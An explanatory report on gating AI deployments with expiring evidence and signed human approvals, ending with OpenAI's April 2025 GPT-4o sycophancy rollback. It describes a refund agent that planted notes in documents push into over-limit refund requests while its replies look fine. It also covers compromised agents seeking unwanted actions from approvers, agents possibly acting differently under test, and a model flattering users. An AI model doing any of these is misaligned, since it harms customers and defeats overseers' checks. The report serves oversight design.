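*AI Deployment Authorisation* carries the label "blueprint", which is fair because it reports no validation of ADAS. It scores no system, real or invented, and describes no trial with a regulator, insurer or hospital. According to its abstract, it demonstrates how ADAS puts the EU AI Act into operation, but the demonstration is mainly a table matching five groups of legal duties to the five scores.

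For the first test, two independent teams could score the same evidence bundle. If their control scores came out at 62 and 78, the hospital's approval would depend on which team did the scoring. A harder test would be to score systems that have already been in use for a few years, using only the evidence available before launch, and see whether the ones ADAS would have denied caused more harm than the others.

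## R-BED: evidence that expires piece by piece

R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) puts dates on each piece of evidence as well as on the approval. An ADAS certificate has only one expiry date, although the evidence behind it can become outdated at very different rates. A test of a spending limit on a server may hold for a year, while a test of a chatbot's answers may be out of date after the next model update. Srivastava, an independent researcher, published the specification as a preprint in November 2026.

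R-BED sorts the questions about a system under thirteen headings: six on technical failure, four on deployment controls and three on consequences. Unlike ADAS, it produces no scores, and good evidence in one of these groups can't make up for a gap in another. R-BED also keeps separate records of the test results, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision.

### The evidence record

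R-BED starts from claims about the configured system that a test could show to be false, such as "the server rejects refunds over the limit, whatever the model asks for". Each piece of evidence for a claim gets an entry in an Evidence Validity Register, which records:

- the claim, with pointers to the test and its logs
- the exact version of each part of the configured system tested
- the operating conditions during the test
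- the evidence's date, owner and uncertainty
- a review-by date and, optionally, a hard expiry date
- the components the evidence depends on, and how critical each one is
- the events that would invalidate the evidence, and the reassessment they would call for
- whether the approval depends on this evidence

Each claim then has one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported (bounded) | Adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the stated versions, population, conditions and period |
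| Refuted | Sound evidence shows a violation |
| Unresolved | The evidence is missing, too thin or too unreliable to settle the claim |
| Not applicable | A documented reason explains why the claim doesn't matter for this system |

A claim that a failure rate is within a given limit counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound on that rate is at or below the limit.

R-BED also grades who produced the evidence, from I0 to I3, and how well a safeguard has proved itself, from L0 to L3.

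| Level | Independence of the evidence (I) | Assurance of a control (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team that builds or runs the system | The control exists and is on record |
| 1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | Reviewers have checked that it works outside the model, that the model can't get round it and that it fails safe |
| 2 | An independent function with its own reporting line | It has met thresholds fixed in advance, under realistic challenge |
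| 3 | An outside party with no commercial stake in the result | An independent party, at I2 or I3, has verified those results |

These are separate scales. The water company's 300 conversations would count as I0 because its own engineers ran them. A control that only its builders have tested can reach L2 but not L3.

Stricter rules apply to "high-consequence" harms, meaning serious or irreversible ones. A harm's classification under R-BED doesn't depend on the safeguards in place, so a team can't avoid the stricter rules by pointing to a good safeguard.

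### Five dispositions and eight rules

The decision at the end of the process is called a disposition, and R-BED has five. They fit the simple model fairly well:

| Disposition | What happens | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The system runs within a stated boundary | Authorised |
| Restrict | The system runs under tight limits while the evidence is incomplete | Authorised for the narrower use only |
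| Escalate | A higher authority has to decide | Not authorised |
| Remediate | The team fixes a fault and arranges an independent retest | Not authorised |
| Stop | The organisation withdraws the system, temporarily or for good | Not authorised; a revocation if the system was already approved |

An R-BED approval stops counting after its end date, although none of the five decisions means "expired". Renewing it takes a new Deploy decision with a new record. An Escalate or Remediate decision blocks any extension but doesn't necessarily end what an earlier approval covers. A support agent could therefore be authorised for 5% of customers but not for the rest.

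A Deploy or Restrict decision has to satisfy eight rules:

1. The authorisation names the person who gave it and has a date and an expiry.
2. It states what would invalidate it and how monitoring would detect those events.
3. The system can't get a Deploy decision if evidence refutes a material claim, or if an absolute prohibition is refuted or unresolved. The team must fix the limits for rate claims before testing.
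4. An unresolved claim about a high-consequence harm also blocks Deploy.
5. A Restrict decision states its scope, exposure limit, duration and population. If a refuted or unresolved claim concerns a high-consequence harm, the decision must also name a tested control, outside the model, that stops the harm from reaching people.
6. A control counts only if there is evidence that it works, and limits on the system's authority must operate outside the model.
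7. For high-consequence harms, the evidence can't all be I0, and the approver can't be the owner of the evaluation or of the business. The record must also cite any specialist security and privacy assessments that are needed.
8. Residual risk appears as an upper bound or as an explicit "unknown", never as zero. Buying insurance or accepting a risk doesn't count as reducing the harm.

Rule 5 closes a common loophole. Releasing a system to 5% of customers limits how many people a fault can affect, but it does not reduce the harm to those people.

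Some of the US federal arrangements would fail these rules. Ongoing authorisation has no end date, so it breaks rule 1. Rule 7 would often disqualify the authorising official, who tends to be the business owner. There is a case for each approach to who signs, because the person responsible for the work understands the effects of a delay and has to live with the result, but also has the most to gain from approval.

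An organisation can make an exception to any rule if it records a reason, an approver and an expiry date. The exception doesn't change the status of the evidence. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy all eight rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

An approval can't outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on. If one drill expires on day 45, the approval ends by day 45, even if every other test is valid until day 90. Approvals also have a maximum term, by default 90 days for the systems that need the closest monitoring and up to a year for the others. These defaults are illustrative, and Srivastava doesn't derive them from data.

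### The refund agent

Srivastava applies this to an invented customer-support agent, much like the water company's assistant. It answers policy questions and can issue refunds up to a limit after an authenticated approval. Somebody could plant a note in the documents the agent reads, telling it to pay more. The agent may then send an over-limit refund request to the payment system while giving the customer a sensible reply.

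A task-success test that marks only the reply would miss this. The example includes no task-success rate, but if the agent gave a good reply in all 20 scenarios with a planted note, it would score 100%, even though three of them produced an over-limit request. Whether any money left the company would depend on a check on the server, which marking replies doesn't test.

The tests of the claims gave these results, all of them invented:

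| Claim | Test | Result | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted note can't override refund policy | Planted notes | 3 of 20 produced an over-limit request | 3.2% to 37.9% | Refuted |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds | Forced requests, tested by the team itself | 0 of 25 completed | 0% to 13.7% | Unresolved |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds | Forced requests, retested independently | 0 of 60 completed | 0% to 6.0% | Supported |
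| Account data goes only to the right customer | Forced requests, tested independently | 0 of 60 disclosed data | 0% to 6.0% | Supported |
| No unauthorised refund is ever completed | No production-like evidence | None | None | Unresolved |

The upper bound from the 25 clean runs was 13.7%, above the team's limit of 10%, and nobody had tested how quickly staff would detect a bad refund. The first disposition was therefore Restrict, with the agent confined to a sandbox. The team then added an independent authorisation service on the server, and a reviewer from outside the team ran the 60 forced requests. The planted notes still produced over-limit requests, but none of the refunds went through.

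The second disposition was also Restrict, this time to a pilot covering 5% of support tickets for 30 days, with humans still approving refunds. The safety argument depends on two server controls, one for refunds and one for account data. The record lists the residual risk of an over-limit refund as "at most 6% per forced attempt" and the risk that the refund policy itself harms customers as unknown. A 6% bound is adequate for a small pilot at best, and Srivastava says a general release would need a far lower bound.

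Rule 3 still blocks Deploy, because the last claim in the table is an absolute prohibition and remains unresolved. The example doesn't specify how much pilot data would resolve it.

The example also seems to leave out a second obstacle. Srivastava writes that broader deployment must wait for evidence on completed refunds and the risk owner's sign-off. But the claim about planted notes is still refuted, and rule 3 doesn't allow Deploy with a refuted material claim. The team would have to make the model resist the notes, or replace the claim with one about refunds actually paid.

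### When a prompt, tool or model changes

R-BED doesn't discard all the evidence whenever something changes. The general idea is well established, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) traces it to methods programmers use to choose which tests to rerun after editing code.

Somebody first logs which component changed and whether the change was a patch, a minor change or a major one. The register then finds every piece of evidence that lists this component as a dependency. The effect depends on the size of the change and on how critical the dependency is:

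| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support a new decision until the team reruns the test, though it can still support the existing approval until a stated deadline. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports its claim, which becomes unresolved again.

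The refund agent has four evidence records. A small edit to the prompt affects none of them, because the refund-limit test lists the prompt only as relevant. A minor change to the control over account data requires a retest of the one record that depends on that control. A minor model update requires a retest of the refund limit and a review of one other record. A major model change invalidates the refund-limit evidence and requires a retest of one record and a review of another. It does not affect the detection-speed test, because that test doesn't depend on the model. The same rules would apply to tools, so a minor update to the refund software would require a retest of any evidence that listed it as critical.

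These results depend heavily on how somebody fills in the list. The example treats the model as critical to the refund-limit test, but the claim is that the server rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model sends, and the testers forced the requests themselves. An engineer could reasonably leave the model off the list, and a major model change, which invalidates the evidence in the example, would then have no effect on it.

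Judging the size of a change also requires judgement. The preprint offers no test for distinguishing a patch from a minor change, and adding one sentence to a prompt may greatly alter a model's behaviour. Small changes can also add up. After twenty patches to the prompt, the register could still be relying on tests of the original prompt. Srivastava leaves this problem out of the model and advises organisations to set their own limit on accumulated patches.

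When evidence behind an approval needs a retest or becomes invalid, the person who gave the approval must review it. The register only flags that a decision is needed, so it doesn't fail closed by itself. The refund agent's approval has a stricter condition and ends with any new version of the model, the tools or the authorisation service. A minor model update would therefore end the approval even if most of the evidence remained valid. In this example, proportional invalidation reduces retesting, but the company still needs a newly signed approval after each such update.

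### Seven untested hypotheses

Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED has no empirical validation. A script reproduces the numbers in the refund example, but this checks only the arithmetic. He also reconstructed the lists of dependencies to produce the results already published in his fuller specification. His public software package doesn't include the Evidence Validity Register.

He offers seven hypotheses for others to test:

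- Trained reviewers who assess the same record agree on its statuses, and on which harms are high-consequence, more often than chance would predict.
- Rebuilding past incidents as R-BED records reveals the gaps that investigators later reported, more often than an unstructured review does.
- Independent testers find failures that a team's assessment of its own system misses.
- Tests with a control switched on and off predict how well it contains failures in real use.
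- Teams can complete a record at an acceptable cost, and doing so changes at least one decision or safeguard.
- The rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported, without blocking many that experts would support.
- With a fixed monitoring budget, giving priority to the most serious consequences prevents more expected harm than giving it to the most frequent problems or spreading the effort evenly.

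The first hypothesis sets a low bar, since reviewers could beat chance and still disagree on a third of the claims. The sixth hypothesis matters most for an evidence gate, because a gate that blocks too many good systems will soon have many exceptions. The validation plan proposes seven studies, and nobody has run any of them.

### Valid evidence that no longer applies

R-BED calls any evidence that has stopped supporting its claim "invalid". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. Suppose a trading agent passed its tests in a calm market, and prices then start to swing violently. The agent hasn't changed and its test results are still genuine and in date, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone. R-BED also records the conditions of each test, but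 its change table lists only parts of the system, so the team would have to write a separate trigger for the market.

Shajari also gives the agent's authority a version number, which he calls an epoch. It goes up whenever what the agent may do changes. For example, an order might be approved under version 41 and then wait in a queue. If the agent's trading limit falls in the meantime, the version becomes 42, and the gate refuses the order until it is approved again.

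He tested the design on a trading program with a simulated broker. In normal conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market entered a state that the evidence didn't cover, the software cut the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and restricted the agent to proposing simulated trades for a human to approve. The full limit came back when the market returned to normal, without new evidence. With the same evidence and market change, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a $5,000 limit. In another test, the gate blocked an order approved under version 1 after the version had moved to 2, and the broker never received it.

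These tests show that the software behaves as its designer intended, and R-BED has no comparable evidence for its register. But Shajari wrote the framework, the software and the scenarios, and has applied for two Canadian patents in this area. The tests fed each change directly to the software, so they don't measure whether it would notice a real market shift in time. The version number also provides no way to recall an order that an outside broker has already accepted. Shajari also acknowledges that an agent able to tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, so evidence could be valid and applicable but still misleading.

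### Dependencies that nobody declared

Both designs rely on somebody listing the right dependencies. If the refund-limit record leaves out the refund software, a complete rewrite of that software has no effect on the record. Srivastava calls an undeclared dependency a defect in the record, but the register cannot detect one.

One of his rules sensibly requires a retest after any change larger than a patch if the evidence has no declared dependencies. But evidence that lists one dependency and omits nine others is exempt, so changes to the nine don't trigger a retest. A team that wants to avoid retests therefore does best to declare very few dependencies, but at least one.

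Shajari's version numbers have the same weakness, because a number changes only after the software detects a change and connects it to the agent's authority. In one of his tests, a new dashboard colour theme correctly left the agent's authority unchanged, since no evidence depended on it. The software would also have ignored a dangerous change if nobody had declared the connection.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which deals with evidence about hardware, gives three conditions for safe reuse. The list of dependencies must include every one that matters, each dependency must be fixed or have a version number, and the original result must still be acceptable in its unchanged context. If these conditions hold, it follows trivially that a change to something the evidence doesn't depend on can't invalidate it, but completing the list is difficult.

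That is especially hard when a supplier hosts the language model. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), the assessed configuration includes the model's weights, system prompts, decoding settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing. A customer usually can't see most of these or record their versions. Even ordinary data pipelines miss dependencies, as Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab's replay showed.

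Rechecking everything after any registered change is a cruder but safer method. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) does this by using a single version number for its whole registry, which creates a lot of unnecessary work. In an invented example in *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a proposal for reusing evidence about AI agents' skills, a change to a tax calculation requires rerunning three of twelve tests, and the other nine results still stand. This saves work only if working out the dependencies takes less work than rerunning those nine tests.

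In R-BED, a change to a component that the evidence doesn't mention could also count as "unknown" until the team either explains in writing why it is irrelevant or reruns the test. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* includes "unknown" among the possible effects of a change and allows reuse only when the list of dependencies is complete. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, similarly marks a claim "unprovable" when something it depends on has changed but the new content isn't available.

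None of the seven hypotheses directly tests whether the register identifies the evidence a change actually affects. *SCAFFOLD* outlines a suitable study that would randomly assign narrow and broad changes, then measure the cost of retesting and the number of defects that selective retesting missed.

Until somebody runs such a study, the best protection against an undeclared dependency is a hard expiry date, which R-BED makes optional. Evidence with only a review-by date can support repeated renewals as long as somebody keeps confirming that it still holds. A hard expiry date should be compulsory for any evidence that an approval depends on, and extending the date should require a new test.

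## Signed human approvals in software release pipelines

R-BED requires each authorisation to name the person who gave it and include an expiry date. Software companies already have most of the tools to check such records automatically. Their release pipelines, the automated steps that turn source code into a running service, routinely sign and verify records about the programs they build.

The basic record is an attestation, a signed statement about one or more files. The in-toto framework gives every attestation the same structure. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) summarises this structure as one or more subjects (the files), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). Software signs a file by signing its hash, as *Sentry* (2025) explains for machine-learning files, so the signature check fails if the file later changes.

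SLSA, a set of security levels for software supply chains, uses this structure for records of how a program was built. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines another record, for the verdict of an automated check. This record holds the result (passed or failed), the time and a hash of the file, and it can also hold hashes of the policy and of the attestations behind the verdict. A customer can rely on the verdict without seeing the supplier's confidential build records. The format has no expiry field, so whoever relies on a summary has to decide how long to accept it.

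A summary with a passing result doesn't replace the director's decision. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating any of these attestations as automatic proof of human authority or system safety.

### Gates that refuse unsigned software

Google's Binary Authorization blocks the deployment of container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) that lack the right signature. According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, a signer signs the image's hash after a required step, such as quality tests. At deployment, the service checks the signature against a stored public key instead of repeating the tests.

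The signer can be a person or an automated process, and the check works the same way for both. A company that wants a human decision therefore needs a separate key that only the approver can use. It also has to turn on blocking, because in "dry run" mode the service logs an unsigned image but lets it through. Even then, the service never blocks images on the exemption list.

GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers a simpler human gate that pauses a deployment until a reviewer approves it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, but only one of them has to approve, so a longer list makes approval easier to get without making the review more thorough. The approval applies to a deployment job, and the company still needs to record what evidence the reviewer relied on and when the approval expires.

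### A sample manifest

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, proposes a "typed" approval record for releases that AI agents assemble from several files. The proposal came out of a failure in his own research software. In one release, every check on the individual files passed, even though the report gave a score of 100 and the evidence in the same package supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate.

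"Typed" means the record specifies which decision the person made. Someone who confirms that a spreadsheet's formulas survived a conversion has not approved sending the file to a client. Liu requires each approval to include the decision type, the approver's role, the exact version of the file, its hash and the time. He forbids reusing an approval for a different file or risk unless an explicit policy allows it.

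His sample record also has a scope, but it lacks the named person, evidence hash, conditions and expiry date that an evidence gate needs. The table adds these and a few other fields in an invented manifest for the water company's assistant.

| Field | Sample value | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The director's name and the identifier of her key | Nobody knows whose decision it was |
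| Role | Director of customer services; may accept losses up to £2,000 a month | Someone accepts a risk above their authority |
| Decision type | Release to customers | The gate treats a code review as permission to launch |
| Artefact hash | Hash of a list covering the prompts, tools, refund limit and model version | An old approval lets a new version through |
| Evidence hash | Hash of the bundle containing the 300 test conversations | Someone swaps in better results after the signature |
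| Policy hash | Hash of the rule "below 1% at 95% confidence" | An approval under a loose threshold satisfies a stricter one |
| Scope | Billing questions and refunds up to £50, in English | The company uses the assistant for work nobody tested |
| Conditions | Staff check a sample of refunds every day | The launch goes ahead without a safeguard the director relied on |
| Time signed | Day 0, 10:00 | Someone approves before the tests have finished |
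| Launch by | Day 2, 10:00 | The team launches long after the review |
| Expiry | Day 90 | The assistant keeps running on old evidence |
| Signature | Made with the director's key, over every field above | Someone edits the scope or the end date |

An ADAS certificate has no equivalent of the approver field. A signer can overrule testers' doubts, as happened at OpenAI before its April 2025 GPT-4o update, so a company could add a field for unresolved objections.

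The artefact hash is the hardest field to fill in accurately. A team might sign only the model's weights and leave out the templates and settings around them, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that this is not enough to protect how the system behaves. It is safer to sign the whole release and check it again when the system runs. The water company can't hash a model that runs on its supplier's servers, so it has to rely on the supplier's version name.

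Matching hashes also don't guarantee that the evidence is about the right version. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, describe a published claim that someone edits after approval. The evidence and signature are genuine but apply to the earlier wording. The gate's version check is meant to catch the same mistake in a software release.

The approver field is also limited in what it can prove. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the draft specification mentioned earlier, sets out signed approvals for single actions, such as a $2.4 million bank transfer. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted internet standard. A receipt in this format proves that a particular key signed, but linking that key to a named person depends on whoever runs the directory of approvers. Schrock also states that "a receipt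 is evidence, not authorization", so the receiving system still has to decide whether to act on it. The water company therefore needs to keep a list of which keys may sign which types of decision, and up to what level of risk.

### Checks first, signature second

The water company's release would go through these steps:

1. The engineers freeze the release and hash everything in it.
2. Automated checks run on the frozen release, and the results go into the evidence bundle.
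3. If a check fails, the release goes back to the engineers. If every check passes, the pipeline sends the director a request.
4. The director reads the bundle and either signs the manifest or refuses, with a reason.
5. The gate verifies the signature, hashes and dates, then launches exactly the frozen version.

Under Liu's rules, any change after the freeze sends the release back to the beginning and voids approvals whose hashes no longer match. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), each check signs its result together with the identifier of one deployment request, so an agent can't reuse a pass from an earlier request. The gate rejects the request if any result is missing or out of date. The vendor's release tool described in Fabric's *Gates and evidence* similarly accepts a verdict only from a test run that the pipeline itself requested.

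A gate should be equally strict about missing signatures. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a gate that can allow, quarantine or block a language model's files, and that checks signatures "when present". That might be reasonable for files from public collections, many of which are unsigned, but if human approval were checked this way, a team could avoid the check by not asking anyone to sign.

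Failed releases should stay out of the director's ordinary queue. If she receives passes and failures in the same format, she has to spot every failure herself and can accidentally override a test by signing in a hurry. *All Four Gates Passed Requirement*, an undated guide with no named author, describes a process that tests performance, fairness, robustness and documentation in that order and stops at the first failure. This saves computing time, but the engineers discover only one problem per round. After a failure, Liu's validator still runs every check that makes sense and reports all the failures together, which is better when each round takes days.

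Passing the tests must not automatically produce the director's signature. If the pipeline held her key and signed whenever the tests passed, the manifest would look the same as one she had signed herself. Schrock prevents this by requiring the approver to hold the key, so that the operator of the approval service can't forge a signature. Fabric lets each customer set a minimum number of human approvals and decide whether AI agents count towards the rest of the total. The record then has to show which approvals came from people and which came from agents, because three approvals could otherwise mean one person and two agents.

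### Exceptions with a reason and an end date

If one of the 300 test conversations ends in a forbidden refund, the release fails to meet the company's limit and the director does not get a routine approval request. She may still have a good reason to launch, such as a billing error that has overwhelmed the call centre.

She would then sign an exception, which is a separate type of decision. It would list the test as failed, explain why she is launching anyway, cap refunds at £10 and end after 14 days. At a failure rate of 1.6%, the upper bound for one failure in 300, the company would make about 15 wrong refunds in that time, costing up to £150, provided the lower cap doesn't change the failure rate.

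*All Four Gates Passed Requirement* allows exceptions for some serious failures, including a drop in accuracy. The organisation's AI governance lead must approve each exception and record its justification, compensating controls and expiry conditions. Nobody can make an exception for a critical failure, such as a fairness failure or a way to bypass human oversight. Minor failures produce only a warning.

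Much therefore depends on how a failure is labelled. In the guide, the same technical expert classifies the failures and approves routine releases, and so could downgrade an awkward result to "minor" and then sign the release. Someone else should classify the failures.

Liu allows a person to accept a risk for one release, identified by its hash, but not to waive the signature check or misstate the evidence. Everyday tools allow much looser exceptions. GitHub lets administrators bypass the approval rules by default, although a team can turn this off. A Binary Authorization exemption can cover a whole folder, including images that nobody has built yet. Companies should also give these standing exceptions a reason and an end date, because an attacker or a hurried engineer will find them more convenient than a signed exception.

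### Separating duties and limiting time

Separation of duties means no one person can build a release, judge it and let it through. GitHub can stop people from approving deployments they started, but a team has to enable that setting. Fabric always blocks self-approval and doesn't let one person approve twice. The highest level in SLSA's *Requirements for producing source* requires two trusted people to review every change to protected code.

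Managing the keys also needs to be separate from signing. If the engineers who sign could add keys to the gate's list, they could approve their own work under a new name. Google Cloud lets a company keep the deployment platform, the public keys and the attestations in three different projects, and notes that security staff often manage the keys while engineers or compliance staff sign.

The sample manifest has two deadlines because an approval can become outdated both before and after launch. *All Four Gates Passed Requirement* accepts a human approval only if it is less than 48 hours old when the system goes live. The guide gives no data to support that limit, so another company could reasonably choose a different one. In Schrock's example of a bank transfer, the approval lasts 15 minutes. A short window makes it less likely that circumstances have changed since the review, but the signer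 has to repeat the review if the launch is delayed.

A launch window doesn't limit how long a release runs once it is live. A release that goes live in the 47th hour could run for years, so the water company needs something that checks the date every day and switches the assistant off after day 90. Binary Authorization's continuous validation, which periodically checks running images against a policy, shows that such a check is practical.

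The software also has to check the expiry date. Tiltack and colleagues built a test system from in-toto and OPA, a program that applies written policies, and found that it didn't check whether a proof had expired. They fixed this by adding the missing rule. A company can test for this mistake by submitting an expired manifest and checking whether the gate refuses it.

The thresholds might also change while a release is waiting for its second signature. Fabric keeps the rules that applied at the first approval until the decision is complete, unless someone reopens the decision, which discards the approvals so far. Schrock's rules don't allow a signature given under one version of a policy to satisfy a requirement in another. Schrock's approach is safer when a company has tightened a threshold because of an incident.

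### Whether signers notice problems

A valid signature doesn't show that the director read the bundle. Two studies from 2026 tested how well approvers notice problems. Both covered single actions by AI agents, such as sending a file, so they are only a rough guide to release decisions, which usually involve more evidence and time.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on real people. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

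The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
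| The user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People shown more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and approved slightly fewer safe ones. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

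Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all the requests in the study were unsafe. Reviewers in a real pipeline, where almost every release has already passed its tests, will probably check less carefully. Requiring a second signature would reduce the share of unsafe requests approved to about 6% if the two reviewers missed problems independently, but it will help less than that because people who read the same display will tend to miss the same things.

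Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, studied who should write what an approver sees. In their experiment, 15 language models from nine vendors, rather than people, acted as approvers for 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. In each attack, a compromised agent asked for something its user didn't want. The models received each request in three forms: the agent's own description, a card that trusted software generated from the actual request, with the agent's explanation attached, and the same card without the explanation.

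Across 6,120 decisions, the models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card with the explanation. Removing the explanation from the card made almost no difference. With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none without it. Of those 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholder text that the researchers had put in the test messages. Excluding those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

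Part of the improvement was inevitable, because some of the agents' descriptions left out the problem and no approver could have found it there. Likewise, a director approving a release who reads only the project team's summary cannot find a problem that the summary omits, however careful she is. The pipeline should generate the display she reviews from the frozen release and the test records, and label the team's summary as the team's own account.

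Kodathala and colleagues also simulated human approvers with rules they wrote themselves. A simulated approver who believed any visible text from the agent let through 54% of the attacks, with or without the trusted card. Removing the agent's explanation cut this to 5%. These figures follow from the assumptions, and the researchers make no claim about how often real people catch attacks.

### Reviewers under volume

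A larger set of real decisions suggests that reviewers become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents on GitHub. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the reviewers' earlier periods to 36.8% in their later ones, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

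The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, because approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The size of the agents' submissions stayed about the same. But all four main agents received updates in 2025, which may have improved their code and so earned more approvals.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so the number of comments would fall in either case, which weakens their argument. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. A company with only its own approval records would also be unable to tell whether its reviewers were becoming more trusting or more careless.

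Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These are all reports of problems, so they don't show how often approvals work.

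### Fewer requests, better displays and planted errors

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and asking people to approve only those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect. It also recommends tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour and how long each review takes. When the queue grows too long, the organisation can add reviewers or pause less important work.

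The water company could let a new colour scheme for the chat window go live without a signature, but a higher refund limit would need one. The director would sign the rule that decides which changes are exempt. She would then be accepting the risk of every change it exempts, so the rule would need its own expiry date.

Requesting fewer approvals doesn't necessarily reduce risk. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, each approval prompt made the reviewer more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Asking about every action let through 35% of attacks, while asking only about payment amounts and new recipients let through 31%. Most of the attacks that got through under the second policy used actions that no longer needed approval. The policies' ranking changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so the simulation can't show which policy is best.

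Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. Rotation may break habits, but it also replaces a reviewer who knows the system with one who doesn't. Long runs are a poor warning sign in an evidence gate because releases reach the signer only after passing their tests, so most should deserve approval. A random audit is fairer, with another qualified person reviewing a sample of approved bundles from scratch, without seeing the original decisions.

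A more direct measure, proposed in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to add known failures to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. At the water company, a planted bundle might contain a forbidden refund that the scorer had marked as correct. The gate would have to detect the planted request and block its launch, even if it had a valid signature.

It is hard to plant enough requests to measure one official's miss rate precisely. The official with 30 systems in the earlier example signs about 120 manifests a year. If six of the requests each year are plants and the official catches all six, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still 39%. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 catches in a row, or almost five years. Pooling the results of several signers gives an estimate sooner, but only for the group. Telling officials about the plants would probably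 make them read more carefully, which may be worth more than an accurate measurement.

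## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good metrics and overruled doubts

A reviewer can also notice a problem and be overruled. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, although some of its testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

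OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives much more detail about the training, the review and the decision to launch.

### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

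In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had more serious effects, such as fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains a model by having it answer prompts, rating the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

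### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence about the combined model. One was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users of the old one.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
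| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Good enough to go on to user tests |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation, judged partly against OpenAI's own principles | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

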